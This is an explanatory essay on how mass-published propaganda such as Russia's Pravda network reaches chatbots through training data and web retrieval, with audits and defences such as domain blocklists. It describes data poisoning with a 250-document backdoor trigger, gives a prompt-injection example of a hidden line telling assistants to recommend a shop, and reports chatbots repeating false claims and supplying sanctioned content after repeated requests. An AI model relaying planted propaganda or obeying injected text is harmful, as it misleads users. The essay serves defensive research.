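# How AI developers defend language models against mass-published manipulative text, and whether honest seeding would be caught too

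## How a web page comes to influence a chatbot's answer

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from enormous amounts of text and produces new text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on these models. Much of the text they learn from comes from the public web, and many chatbots can also search the web while they answer. Anyone who can put up a website therefore has a chance, usually very small, of changing what a chatbot tells other people.

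Some publishers put out pages in bulk to try to influence chatbots' answers. They include state propagandists, companies that want chatbots to recommend their products, and a few people promoting causes they sincerely believe in. AI developers, and the organisations that supply them with text and search results, have several defences against this manipulation. Each defence works at a particular point between the publisher and the user, and the easiest way to see where is to follow one page.

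Suppose someone publishes an 800-word article saying that a small town's tap water is safe to drink. The author might be a chemist who tested the water or the press office of a factory upstream.

### The training path

A language model learns from a training corpus, the text its developer collects before release. A web page can influence the model by being in that corpus, a route called the training path.

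The process starts with a crawler, a program that visits web pages and saves copies. The best-documented one belongs to Common Crawl, a non-profit that gives away its archive of the web. The crawler finds pages by following links and by reading sitemaps, the lists of page addresses that many sites provide. According to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it generally takes a random selection of a site's pages, so it may miss the water article. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the crawler ran from 7 to 20 August and that the organisation released 2.14 billion pages four days later. About a third of them came from addresses that no earlier crawl had visited.

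Developers also run their own crawlers. OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect text that may go into training, and Anthropic uses ClaudeBot. A site owner can tell any of these crawlers to stay out with robots.txt, a small file that states which parts of a site they may visit. Compliance is voluntary, but Common Crawl and Anthropic both promise to comply. Since 30 October 2026, Anthropic has also honoured a general "no AI training" signal, which spares site owners from naming each company's crawler.

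These opt-outs remove text from the corpus, but not the text a defender would want removed. A publisher who wants language models to absorb his text has no reason to block crawlers, while a newspaper that depends on subscriptions has several. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found what looks like this effect in state media, which range from independent public broadcasters like the BBC to government mouthpieces like Russia's RT. In English web crawls, outlets under government editorial control supplied 39% of all state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Much of the rise came from late 2024 on, when pages from the independent outlets fell several-fold and pages from the controlled ones changed far less. Li and colleagues attribute this to publishers blocking crawlers. They applied the 2025 classification of outlets to every year, which exaggerates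 the change somewhat (with the 2022 classification, the share rises from 33% to 82%), and state media as a whole made up only 0.19% of the English pages in 2025.

Next, software turns the raw archive into a corpus by extracting the readable text from each page's code, discarding documents that fail various filters, and removing repeated copies. FineWeb, the public corpus in which Li and colleagues looked for state media, was made this way. Its English part holds over 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) from Common Crawl archives of 2013 to 2025. If the water article is kept, it adds about a thousand tokens.

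A page archived by Common Crawl may well not make it into a model's training data. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit of Common Crawl by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), includes the caveat that a page in the archive need not be in any model's training data. Meta, for example, does its own deduplication, filtering and quality scoring before training a model.

During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token. After each batch of text, the training software slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the right prediction more likely. An article changes these weights, but the finished model has no copy of it to look up. However, a model can learn to recite a text that recurs often enough. Training takes months. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has a knowledge cutoff of December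 2023, so an article published in January 2024 could not have affected it this way.

### The retrieval path

In the retrieval path, the chatbot finds a page by search and reads it while answering, so the page influences the answer without changing the model's weights.

Search also starts with a crawler, though often a different one from the crawler that collects training data. OpenAI's OAI-SearchBot and Anthropic's Claude-SearchBot gather pages for search. Each company also has a bot that opens a page when a user's question calls for it. A site owner can allow the search crawler and block the training crawler. If a site allows both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for search and training.

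Now a resident asks ChatGPT whether the water is safe. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the system may use outside search providers, and when it does, it typically rewrites the question into one or more targeted queries. After looking at the first results, it may send narrower ones. In OpenAI's example, a biotech researcher asks about cancer drugs that target CCR8, and ChatGPT searches for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", then later for one particular compound. For the resident, the query might be the town's name plus "drinking water test results".

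A ranking step then orders the results. The software places the question and text from some of the pages in the model's context, which is the text the model processes as it writes. The model composes an answer from this material and what it learned in training, often citing the pages with links. OpenAI warns users that the results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or wrong.

The pages a model retrieves affect its answer. Li and colleagues tested this on territorial disputes by having models retrieve articles from one country's state media before answering. The answers moved towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English and thus aimed at foreigners.

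A web page can influence a chatbot's answer very soon after it is published. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Gemini repeated a BBC reporter's invented claim about himself within a day of his posting it.

### Why the two paths need different defences

Speed affects the defender as well as the publisher. Developers building a training corpus work with a fixed collection of text, so they can run a slow filter, inspect a sample of what it removed, and run it again with different settings. A chatbot that searches the web has only seconds to filter what it finds, and the pages may be only hours old.

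If the town's water turns out to contain lead and the article is false, the error can be corrected quickly on the retrieval path. The search company can drop the page from its index, or the chatbot's developer can block the site, and the chatbot will no longer use the page in its next answer. Site owners can also withdraw their own pages quickly, since ChatGPT's search takes about 24 hours to adjust to a change in robots.txt.

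On the training path, copies of a web page accumulate and can remain after its publisher asks for removal. Common Crawl's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025) explains that the organisation cannot edit its archive files after publication without breaking their integrity. When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl leaves the pages out of later crawls and makes them inaccessible through its public tools, but the old files stay unchanged. Press Gazette reports that Common Crawl agreed to remove *The New York Times*'s articles, and that *The Atlantic* later reported they were still available. Anthropic's commitment to sites that block ClaudeBot likewise covers only "future materials".

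DFRLab probably goes too far in holding that a full and very expensive retraining is the only fix for models that have already learned from the page. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted an unwanted behaviour in a model and found that it weakened as they continued training on clean text. But it weakened slowly, and DFRLab is right that no fix for a trained model is as simple as removing a page from an index.

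The number of documents needed also differs. For retrieval, one can be enough, especially in a data void, a topic on which reliable sources have published so little that a search returns whatever exists. One small town's tap water is probably such a topic, and hot-dog eating by technology journalists certainly was.

The number of documents needed to influence a model through its training depends on what the publisher wants to change. Souly and colleagues failed to plant their chosen behaviour with 100 documents, but 250 were enough in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. DFRLab cites the 250 figure as grounds for alarm about propaganda, but I don't think it supports that conclusion.

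The planted behaviour was narrow. The model produced gibberish when a particular trigger phrase appeared in the prompt and wrote normally otherwise. Because the trigger was made up, no other text in the corpus influenced what the model learned to write after it. An article on a subject that thousands of other pages discuss would be only one influence among many, and the experiment did not measure that case.

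Control over the steps is also split. The corpus builder decides what goes into training, and may be an outside organisation, the developer, or both in turn. A search company decides what its index holds and what ranks first, and the chatbot's developer decides what the model does with the results. When ChatGPT's search was new, an OpenAI vice president named Microsoft's Bing as one of the engines behind it, and Fortune (2024) noted that OpenAI had not named the others. A developer that uses another firm's search engine relies on that firm's spam rules for much of what reaches its model, though it can still reject results it distrusts.

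### What to call it

Seeding means publishing text to change what language models learn or say, whatever the motive. If either the factory's press office or the chemist put up the water article so that chatbots would reassure the residents, that was seeding. Benign seeding is seeding by people who believe what they publish, do not hide who they are, and mean to do good. The chemist's seeding would be benign as long as she signed the article.

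A content farm is a site or group of sites that publishes large amounts of cheaply produced text for an ulterior purpose, in this case to influence language models. The best-known example is the pro-Kremlin Pravda network. *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (Axios, 2025) reports that the network's roughly 150 sites republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and write nothing themselves. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, coined the term "LLM grooming" with the Pravda network in mind. The term means flooding the web with propaganda so that language models absorb it.

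A related commercial practice is generative engine optimization (GEO), which means shaping web content so that AI answer systems retrieve, cite or recommend it. A mattress maker practises GEO when it rewrites its product pages as short, quotable answers to the questions buyers ask chatbots. GEO is not inherently underhand, and Common Crawl offers practitioners a free guide to staying visible to crawlers.

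Data poisoning is placing text in a training corpus so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants, as Souly and colleagues did with their gibberish trigger. DFRLab uses "AI poisoning" more broadly, for propaganda on either path, but the narrower sense distinguishes the two paths, which call for different remedies.

### Seeding is not prompt injection

So far, this section has covered text that a publisher offers to models as information. In prompt injection, someone instead plants instructions for the model in material it will process. For example, a web page might contain a line, invisible to human visitors, that tells any AI assistant reading the page to recommend a certain shop. A link could also open a chatbot with such an instruction already typed in.

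Some site owners publish a file named llms.txt, which describes their site for language models. Common Crawl analysed 584,107 of these files from its July 2026 crawl and found prompt injections in a few. The rest may be informative or self-serving, but they contain no attempt to take over the model that reads them.

Developers defend against prompt injection by trying to make the model treat retrieved text as information and never as a command. A model that always did this could still base its answer on the water article, because the article contains no commands. Prompt injection therefore needs its own defences and is outside the subject here.

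### The defences, in order

A page that sets out on both paths can meet five kinds of defence, roughly in this order:

1. Domain blocklists, which are lists of websites whose pages a corpus builder or search company drops without examining them one by one.
2. Near-duplicate removal, which finds texts that are almost the same and keeps one copy.
3. Classifiers, above all the quality classifier, a small model that scores each document so that the corpus builder can drop the low-scoring ones.
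4. Search engines' spam rules, under which a search company demotes or removes pages that exist to manipulate its results.
5. The chatbot's handling of sources as it writes an answer, including which of the retrieved pages it relies on and whether it names them.

Blocklists can work on both paths. Near-duplicate removal and classifiers mainly guard the training corpus, and the last two defences apply only to retrieval.

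Every filter also produces false positives, which are legitimate documents removed by mistake. The chemist has reason to worry that her article will be one. It might match the press office's almost word for word, and if she persuades forty other sites to carry it, the pattern of publication will also resemble a content farm's. Nothing on the page shows that she is sincere. Can any of the five defences tell her seeding from the factory's?

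## What the content farms publish and how often chatbots repeat it

Most of what researchers know about content farms aimed at language models comes from one case, the Pravda network. VIGINUM, the French government agency that tracks foreign interference online, exposed it in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. Several groups have since tested how often chatbots repeat Russian propaganda, and their best-known results range from 5% to a third of answers. The gap is smaller than it looks, because the groups asked different kinds of questions and counted different things.

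### What the Pravda network publishes

The network's founder and operator is Yevgeny Shevchenko, a web developer from Crimea, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. The article relies on a biography by EK Stratcom Centre, a group of exiled Russian professionals who advise Western governments on Kremlin operations. Shevchenko also worked in search engine optimisation (SEO), which means getting pages to rank high in search results. He began building the network after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and 41 new domains went online between April and December 2022. The EU sanctioned him in July 2025.

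Estimates of the network's size depend on the date and what counts as a site. NewsGuard, a US company that rates the reliability of news sites, counted 150 domains aimed at 49 countries in early 2025. Re: Russia reports about 180 domains and subdomains.

Journalists most often quote the American Sunlight Project's figure of 3.6 million articles in 2024. This is probably an extrapolation, since Baltic Sentinel's *The Kremlin Has Infiltrated Western Chatbots, Including ChatGPT* gives a rate of 20,000 articles in 48 hours, or 3.65 million a year. DFRLab's *Russia’s Pravda network in numbers* puts the total for the network's whole life at just over 3.7 million, excluding some of the Ukrainian sites. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless the network published nearly everything in 2024.

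Katharina Bews, a data journalist at the German public broadcaster NDR, analysed hundreds of thousands of articles from the German edition. According to Centrum.cz, the edition published more than 800,000 articles in the three years after its launch in June 2023, but only about 100 a day in June 2026. If both figures are right, it has slowed to about a seventh of its three-year average of roughly 730 articles a day.

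Bews found that 80% of the sources the German edition copies from were Telegram channels. Some of these belong to state media such as RT, while others have names like "Lame Duck" and "The Chancellor's Daddy". The articles flatter Russia or describe Germany as in economic ruin. They include invented stories, deepfake photographs and translation mistakes. DFRLab counted citations of conventional news outlets, including 59,000 of the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* and 54,000 of RT.

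This copying also keeps banned material in circulation. The EU has prohibited the distribution of RT, Sputnik and other state outlets since the invasion, but DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) reports that the network still passes their content on to European readers. The Alliance for Securing Democracy searched for copies of a sample of articles from RT's German service and found 24 domains, including Pravda sites, that had each reused at least ten of the articles.

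Few people read the copies. United24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, cites NewsGuard's figures of 955 unique visitors a month for Pravda-en.com and 1,006 for the network's NATO site. The American Sunlight Project found that the network's 67 Telegram channels averaged 43 followers each.

### Whether language models are the target

If almost nobody reads the sites, they may be written for AI systems to read. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) present this as the network's deliberate strategy in their NewsGuard report, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. The American Sunlight Project called AI the likely main target, and DFRLab considers it almost certain that the network's operators want to shape chatbots' responses.

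All three judgements are inferred from the network's behaviour, which other motives could also explain. An SEO specialist might publish in bulk to rank in ordinary search results, and a contractor might do it to impress whoever pays him. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) note in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that Kremlin disinformation campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. The operators also still seek human readers. Aksyonova, writing for the Ukrainian media watchdog Detector Media, found that the German edition asks readers to subscribe to its channel on Max, a Russian messaging app.

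People who work for Russia have stated the aim outright, though not about this network. John Mark Dougan, a former Florida sheriff's deputy who fled to Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials there in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could change what AI produces. *Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront* (Bernhard, 2026) uses files hacked from Dougan's systems to identify his financiers and show how extensively he worked for Russia. But he is known for his own disinformation campaigns. EK Stratcom Centre thinks he probably has some part in the Pravda network's influence on AI, but that doesn't establish that he speaks for the network.

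The best documentary evidence comes from the leaked files of the Social Design Agency, a firm that works for Vladimir Putin's presidential administration. Watson's *Geheime Dokumente enthüllen* carries an investigation of the files by the German news site t-online. A plan called "Projects 2026" describes a German-language Wikipedia clone that already had over 200,000 pages. The clone was meant partly to train AI platforms such as ChatGPT on disinformation, and the agency planned to add about 500 hand-edited articles a month. Thomas Rid, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University who has studied an earlier leak from the agency, has little doubt that the new files are authentic.

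So at least one Kremlin contractor is trying to reach language models by publishing in bulk. That makes it more plausible that the Pravda network has the same aim, but no comparable document from Shevchenko's operation has become public. The contractor's plan also isn't evidence that the method works.

### The audits side by side

To find out whether such text reaches users, researchers put questions to chatbots and score the answers. Sadeghi and Blachez's March 2025 audit for NewsGuard made the network famous. Alyukov and colleagues repeated some of its questions the following month and got a different result. Maristany de las Casas (2025) looked for Russian state sources of every kind in *Talking points*, an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD).

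Three more audits followed in 2026. The British think tank Demos tested claims from a single sanctioned outlet (Nilsson-Julien, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*). NDR ran 30 queries alongside its analysis of the German edition. The press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders asked chatbots to fetch material from banned outlets (ABC Color, *ChatGPT, Gemini y otros chatbots permiten acceder a medios rusos sancionados*, 2026).

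| Audit | Prompts | Chatbots and languages | What the auditors counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 (Sadeghi and Blachez) | 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread | Ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot | Answers that repeated the claim, debunked it or did neither | 33.5% repeated, 48.2% debunked, 18.2% neither |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 yes-or-no questions: 5 from NewsGuard, 3 on widely debunked claims, 5 on obscure ones | ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, in English; 416 answers | Answers that confirmed the claim, and answers that linked to the network | 5% confirmed, 8% linked |
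| ISD, October 2025 (Maristany de las Casas) | 15 questions about the war, a third each neutral, biased and "malicious" | ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, in five languages; 300 answers | Answers that cited any source attributed to the Russian state | 18%; only two links to the Pravda network |
| Demos, July 2026 (Nilsson-Julien) | 50 narratives from ten articles by one sanctioned outlet | Five models, in English, French and German; 3,000 answers | Answers that could serve the propaganda, that left out the source's status, or that rejected the claim | 16.6%, 30.9% and 52% |
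| NDR, 2026 (Centrum.cz) | 30 queries | Several chatbots | Answers that cited the Pravda network | 2 of 30 |
| Reporters Without Borders, September 2026 (ABC Color) | Requests for content from six banned outlets | Seven chatbots | Whether the chatbot supplied it | ChatGPT, Claude and Grok complied most readily; only Meta AI refused consistently |

### Why the numbers differ

NewsGuard's 33.5% figure measures how often chatbots repeated false claims, regardless of the source. A chatbot can repeat a false claim without citing anyone, and it can also cite a propaganda site to contradict it. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* notes that some answers that debunked a claim also cited the misleading sites.

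The first two audits are much closer in how often chatbots cited the network. NewsGuard's percentages are consistent with a total of 450 answers, three for each claim and chatbot, and Baltic Sentinel reports that the chatbots cited pages from the network 56 times. At most 12% of answers therefore included such a citation, compared with 8% in the audit by Alyukov and colleagues. The audits differ mainly in how often the chatbots endorsed what they found.

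Alyukov and colleagues read all 34 answers that linked to the network and found only four that used the link to support a false claim. This is only partly reassuring, because ten of the other answers presented the claim as a matter of conflicting reports, and just one identified a Pravda site as a known source of disinformation. A reader could conclude that serious outlets disagree about whether NATO has officers stationed in Odesa.

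In ISD's audit, chatbots cited Russian state sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones and 24% of answers to those ISD called malicious. A neutral question asked what the main obstacles to peace were. In the malicious version, a supposed journalist asked for details of how Ukraine and NATO were dragging out the war for profit. A chatbot that looks for pages matching the malicious request will naturally find more propaganda, and ISD counted citations whether or not the answer endorsed the source.

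Reporters Without Borders went further and asked chatbots directly for the banned outlets' content. The results are relevant to sanctions because they show what chatbots will fetch on request, but they don't show how often someone with an ordinary question receives propaganda. Asking again also changed some results. Gemini at first declined to provide links because of the sanctions, though it offered a summary, and then complied in a later conversation. Blick's *ChatGPT et d'autres IA ignorent les sanctions contre Moscou* reports that Mistral's chatbot, Vibe, also complied after repeated requests.

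The chatbots did better on familiar subjects. In an audit described by Centrum.cz, researcher Ihor Samokhodskyi asked six of them seven questions about well-known Russian narratives. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok answered 86% to 95% correctly and never openly endorsed the propaganda, though they sometimes presented established facts as a dispute between two sides. DeepSeek was accurate in English and Ukrainian but used Kremlin terminology in two of its seven Russian answers. Alice, from the Russian company Yandex, supported the propaganda in six of seven Russian answers and refused to answer six of the seven questions in English. Yandex's own restrictions are a more likely cause than seeding, because Samokhodskyi saw Alice generate a truthful answer about the Bucha massacre and then replace it with a refusal.

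Results also vary between products. Of the 34 links to the network that Alyukov and colleagues found, Copilot supplied 28 and Grok-2 six, while ChatGPT-4o and Gemini supplied none. The researchers let each chatbot decide whether to search the web, as most users would. In a small additional test, the newer Grok-3 supported false claims in 10% of its answers and Grok-2 in none.

Each of the larger headline figures has drawn objections. According to Alyukov and colleagues, NewsGuard published neither its full set of prompts nor its coding scheme, chose obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and did not distinguish chatbots that repeated a claim from chatbots that flagged it as disinformation. The first complaint is the most serious because nobody else can check the scoring. The last is harder to reconcile with NewsGuard's separate count of debunked claims. NewsGuard also has a commercial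 interest in the subject. It released the audit alongside a new paid service to protect language models from foreign influence operations.

The Demos audit concerned the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which presents itself as a human rights organisation. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it in 2021. One of its lurid claims is that Ukraine puts the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini cited an article by the foundation as evidence for this.

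OpenAI objected that it had since retired this model, which was available only to developers through its programming interface (API) and never in ChatGPT. Mistral similarly distinguished the raw model that Demos tested from its finished product, which has reasoning and context scanning built in. Both objections are fair where ordinary users are concerned, but developers build their own products on models they reach through an API, so a failure in one of those models can still reach the public under another company's name. *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026), a summary by the Demos report's lead author, calls the five systems frontier models, which is a generous description of GPT-4.1 Mini and Mistral Small 3.2.

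In the middle category of the Demos results, which made up 30.9% of answers, the model discussed the topic without mentioning that the foundation was under sanctions. Adding these omissions to the 16.6% would nearly triple the apparent success of the propaganda. The 16.6% figure is the better measure of harm, and it applies to one outlet's strangest stories.

### Grooming or data voids

These results have two competing explanations. The grooming explanation is that propagandists flood the web so that chatbots will pick up their claims, and that this works. The data-void explanation is that chatbots cite propaganda mainly when reliable sources have written nothing on the question, and would do so even if no one had tried to manipulate them.

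Alyukov and colleagues argue that data voids explain why chatbots cite the network. All 34 links to it came in reply to narrow questions, whereas the researchers reasoned that successful grooming would lead chatbots to cite it on all sorts of questions. No chatbot cited the network when asked whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, a claim that many news organisations have examined, but Copilot cited it in half its answers when asked whether the Pentagon supervised 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

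They argue that propaganda reaches a user only if someone asks a very specific question about a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards then fail. ISD's two links in 300 answers and NDR's two in 30 queries also suggest that the network seldom appears in chatbot answers. An Estonian example fits the same pattern, but with a source outside the network. A journalist at the newspaper *Postimees* asked ChatGPT about two local pro-Kremlin figures, who get little coverage worldwide, and the chatbot repeatedly cited the Russian state news agency TASS.

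When newspapers block crawlers, they can create a data void even on a subject that journalists have covered thoroughly. FDD (2026), a memo by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, identifies paywalls as a further barrier, while state media from Russia, China, Qatar and Turkey stay open.

The audit by Alyukov and colleagues provides less evidence than its total of 416 answers implies, because each chatbot answered each question eight times, usually in much the same way. The 34 links came from only five combinations of a question and a chatbot, and half of the ten narrow questions produced no links. A data void seems to make a citation possible, but whether one appears still depends on the chatbot and its search engine.

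Data voids also explain the links to the network better than they explain the false answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, and it never linked to the network. The researchers doubt that these answers were hallucinations (made up by the model), partly because several chatbots made the same mistake. That argument is weak when a yes-or-no question already contains the false claim, because two chatbots can independently guess "yes".

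The grooming account is strongest on the questions where Alyukov and colleagues found the links. A chatbot asked about 13 Pentagon laboratories in Armenia finds little reliable coverage because the story is propaganda. This data void helps the propagandist, but the chatbot would have had no such page to cite if nobody had published the story.

Alyukov and colleagues concede that a campaign could target particular gaps in coverage, but say that the Pravda network translates whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish, whether or not Western media have covered the subject. If it were looking for gaps, they argue, it would concentrate on obscure topics. This is a good argument against careful targeting, but a publisher who copies everything will still fill many gaps by accident and have the most influence where nobody else has written. We would therefore expect citations to be confined to narrow questions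 whether or not the network targeted gaps deliberately.

Other operations provide clearer cases of planted material reaching an answer. Wannenmacher (2026), in *Russische Medienfälschungen*, describes a NewsGuard case in which someone forged an article under the name of the French magazine *Le Point*. Three days later, Google's AI-written search overview presented its content as true. Miller reports that the models in the Demos audit cited the foundation's material through 437 different links, across a group of sites that made one source look like many. He also observes that 98% of the foundation's pages allowed AI crawlers unlimited access to their text, but this is weaker evidence of a plan because open access is the default.

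The two accounts are therefore compatible. Data voids explain which questions are vulnerable, and bulk publication explains why a particular falsehood fills those voids. How often real users ask such questions remains in dispute. None of the auditors sampled ordinary conversations, and Alyukov and colleagues call on AI companies to release aggregated data about them. Without such data, the share of chatbot answers that contain Russian propaganda is unknown, because 5% and 33% are failure rates on hand-picked questions.

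### Mostly a test of the retrieval path

Most of the evidence is about data that chatbots retrieve, which is also what Sadeghi and Blachez wrote about. News reports, however, have often described these audits as evidence that propaganda has entered the models' training. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), for example, attributes NewsGuard's results to articles in the training data.

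When a chatbot links to a page its search has just found, retrieval is enough to explain the citation. This applies to the ISD and NDR results and to the Pravda links counted by Alyukov and colleagues. The tests by Reporters Without Borders also depended on chatbots fetching pages. Miller attributes the Demos results to manipulated retrieval and distinguishes this from an attack on training data. Three days is far too short for a model to have learned the forged *Le Point* article in training.

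False answers without a link are harder to trace. Alyukov and colleagues found 17 of them, including all 14 from Gemini. The model might have learned the claim in training, read it on a page it did not list, or guessed. Testers could narrow down the cause by asking the same questions with web search switched off, and by comparing claims that appeared before a model's knowledge cutoff with those that appeared after. None of the six audits made that comparison.

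DFRLab's audit of Common Crawl offers direct evidence on the training path: it found the network's pages in the archive and some signs that models had absorbed them. Questioning a finished chatbot with search switched on cannot show whether enough of those pages survive a corpus builder's filters to change what a model says.

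## Blocking by website

The simplest defence against a content farm is to block its websites. The filter checks only a page's address, not its text, so it takes little enough computing to run on billions of archived pages and is fast enough to run on search results while a user waits.

### How a domain blocklist works

Each archived page comes with its URL, the address where the crawler found it. The filter cuts the URL down to the domain, the name that someone registered. For a page at en.wikipedia.org, the domain is wikipedia.org, and "en" marks a subdomain, a division of the site that the domain's owner can create at will. The filter looks the domain up in one or more blocklists. If it finds a match, it drops the document. Otherwise, it passes the document to the next filter. On the retrieval path, a search company can run the same check on its index, and a chatbot's developer can run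 it on the search results.

Matching on the registered domain lets a single blocklist entry remove all of a site's subdomains. This helps against a network that runs some of its editions on subdomains, as the Pravda network does. But on a blogging or social media platform, one entry also removes thousands of unrelated authors.

Many lists of websites to block are free. For example, *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) merged four public sources, including a Wikipedia list of disinformation sites and the research dataset EUvsDisinfo, into one list of Russian propaganda sites.

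Some national regulators also publish lists of the domains that they think the EU's ban on Russian state outlets covers. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the media ban (2026) links to lists from Lithuania, Austria, Estonia and Denmark, and warns that they are incomplete.

Developers can also buy ratings of news sites from NewsGuard. NewsGuard audits AI companies' chatbots too, so some of the companies it grades may be its customers. This is a reason to check its audits, but it doesn't make its site ratings wrong. Lin and colleagues, whose reliability list Tonneau and colleagues used to sort their sources, reported in 2023 that different sets of ratings for news domains largely agree.

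Finally, developers can check the most frequent domains in their own data by hand. A few large sites supply a disproportionate share of most corpora, so one person can remove a lot of bad text this way in an afternoon. The method works less well against a content farm that spreads its articles over many small sites.

### TildeOpen, the documented case

*TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde used such lists for TildeOpen, a model with 30 billion parameters for 34 European languages. Tilde did not crawl the web itself. It took most of its text from public corpora, including FineWeb 2, a multilingual counterpart of FineWeb.

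They first examined the 300 most frequent domains in each language and found unsafe material and poor machine translations. They then dropped every document from any domain on public blocklists or their own. They also dropped domains with pornographic keywords in their names and sources with more than four subdomains, which they say typically contain spam. Taken literally, the subdomain rule would remove Wikipedia, which gives every language its own subdomain, so they presumably meant addresses with more than four levels or made exceptions.

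The blocklists covered known sources of disinformation in all 34 languages, and Bergmanis and colleagues name the Pravda network among the blocked sites. To justify the effort, they cite the scale of Russian state propaganda on the web and NewsGuard's audit. Since the audit mostly tested retrieval, it is weak evidence that a training corpus needs this filter.

The team still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the Russian text that remained after they applied the domain lists, so they added a second filter that removed documents by topic. They report that the topic filter removed about 5% of their Russian documents, but they give no such figure for the domain lists.

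TildeOpen's developers also did not measure whether blocking changed the model. Testing this directly would require training a second model on the unfiltered text and comparing the two, which they considered too expensive at this scale. They have not tested TildeOpen for political bias either, and they warn that it may still sometimes produce Russian propaganda. Their work shows that a propaganda blocklist is feasible for a small developer, but its benefit remains unknown.

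### Are the network's domains sanctioned?

Bergmanis and colleagues present the domain filter as compliance with the law, which they call "a legal obligation and not a research decision or an editorial choice". They cite the EU's ban on Russian state outlets, which the EU's General Court upheld after RT France challenged it. National regulators have restricted more domains, and the team describes the decisions of Latvia's media council as binding across the EU. The team counts the Pravda network among the sanctioned domains.

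The Council of the EU has sanctioned the network's operators. Its *Council Decision (CFSP) 2024/2643* (2024), as amended up to March 2026, has listed Yevgeny Shevchenko and his company Tigerweb since 15 July 2025 for running the network, which appears there under its French name, Portal Kombat. The listing freezes their assets and forbids anyone to make funds or economic resources available to them.

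An asset freeze differs from a ban on content. The same decision also contains a broadcasting ban, but the annex for banned outlets lists no names. Tigerweb's entry gives only the company's own web address and refers to the Pravda sites as "various so-called 'informational portals'". A developer who compiled a blocklist from this document would block the web design firm and miss the Pravda sites.

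The timing also casts some doubt on the legal argument. Bergmanis and colleagues were already collecting GPT-4.1's translation scores for comparison in July 2025, the month of the listing, so they had probably filtered their training data before then.

They cite an older ban, Article 2f of Regulation 833/2014, which applies to outlets named in the regulation's Annex XV. The Council has added to that list several times. Babel's *Shadow fleet and propagandists* names the eight outlets added in the EU's 16th sanctions package, which include Lenta and NewsFront but not the Pravda network.

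Some broader rules may still cover the Pravda network's sites. According to the Commission, the ban extends to new domains that a banned outlet controls or that someone uses to get round the ban. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (2026) widened the ban in April 2026 to entities that mirror a banned outlet's content. The regulation's explanatory recital doesn't name the Pravda network, but its description partly fits the network. The German edition copies mostly from Telegram channels, so a lawyer could dispute whether it is a mirror.

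The asset freeze might also lead indirectly to a content ban. In guidance on a different sanctions list, the Commission says that broadcasting a listed outlet's content is prohibited, because media content can earn advertising money and is therefore an economic resource. The decision against Tigerweb contains the same prohibition on providing economic resources, so the same reasoning would apply.

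It is therefore fair to call the network "sanctioned", but to find out whether a particular domain is banned, a developer has to check the current Annex XV and then interpret the rules on mirrors and circumvention. One regulator's list is unlikely to determine what is banned across the EU, since the Commission calls the national lists "indicative and non-exhaustive".

It is less clear that any of these rules apply to training. The Commission defines the banned activity as distributing content to an audience by any means, and says search engines and caching services can fall under the ban. It also cites a recent judgment by the EU's Court of Justice that the ban binds anyone directly or indirectly responsible for making the content available to the public, including someone who runs a website unpaid.

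A chatbot that fetches an RT article for a user in Paris looks a lot like a service of that kind. A training corpus that stays inside a company has no audience, and the Commission's guidance doesn't mention AI training. The argument that the finished model distributes the content is most convincing where the model closely reproduces a banned text. TildeOpen's makers had good reasons to drop these domains from their training data, but the duty they describe is much better established for retrieval than for training.

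### Blocking by other developers

Bergmanis and colleagues believe they were the first to filter Russian state propaganda out of training data. They can only have checked what other developers published, and another company could have dropped the same sites without disclosing it, so TildeOpen is best regarded as the first documented case.

The public corpora that many developers start from evidently contain such material, since TildeOpen's makers found it in the corpora they used. Companies such as Meta filter this text again before training, but an outsider can't tell whether their blocklists include propaganda sites or only the usual pornography and spam sites.

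Chatbots' behaviour offers some clues about blocking during retrieval. Meta AI refused requests from Reporters Without Borders, and so did Gemini at first, which suggests that some rule about banned outlets was in effect.

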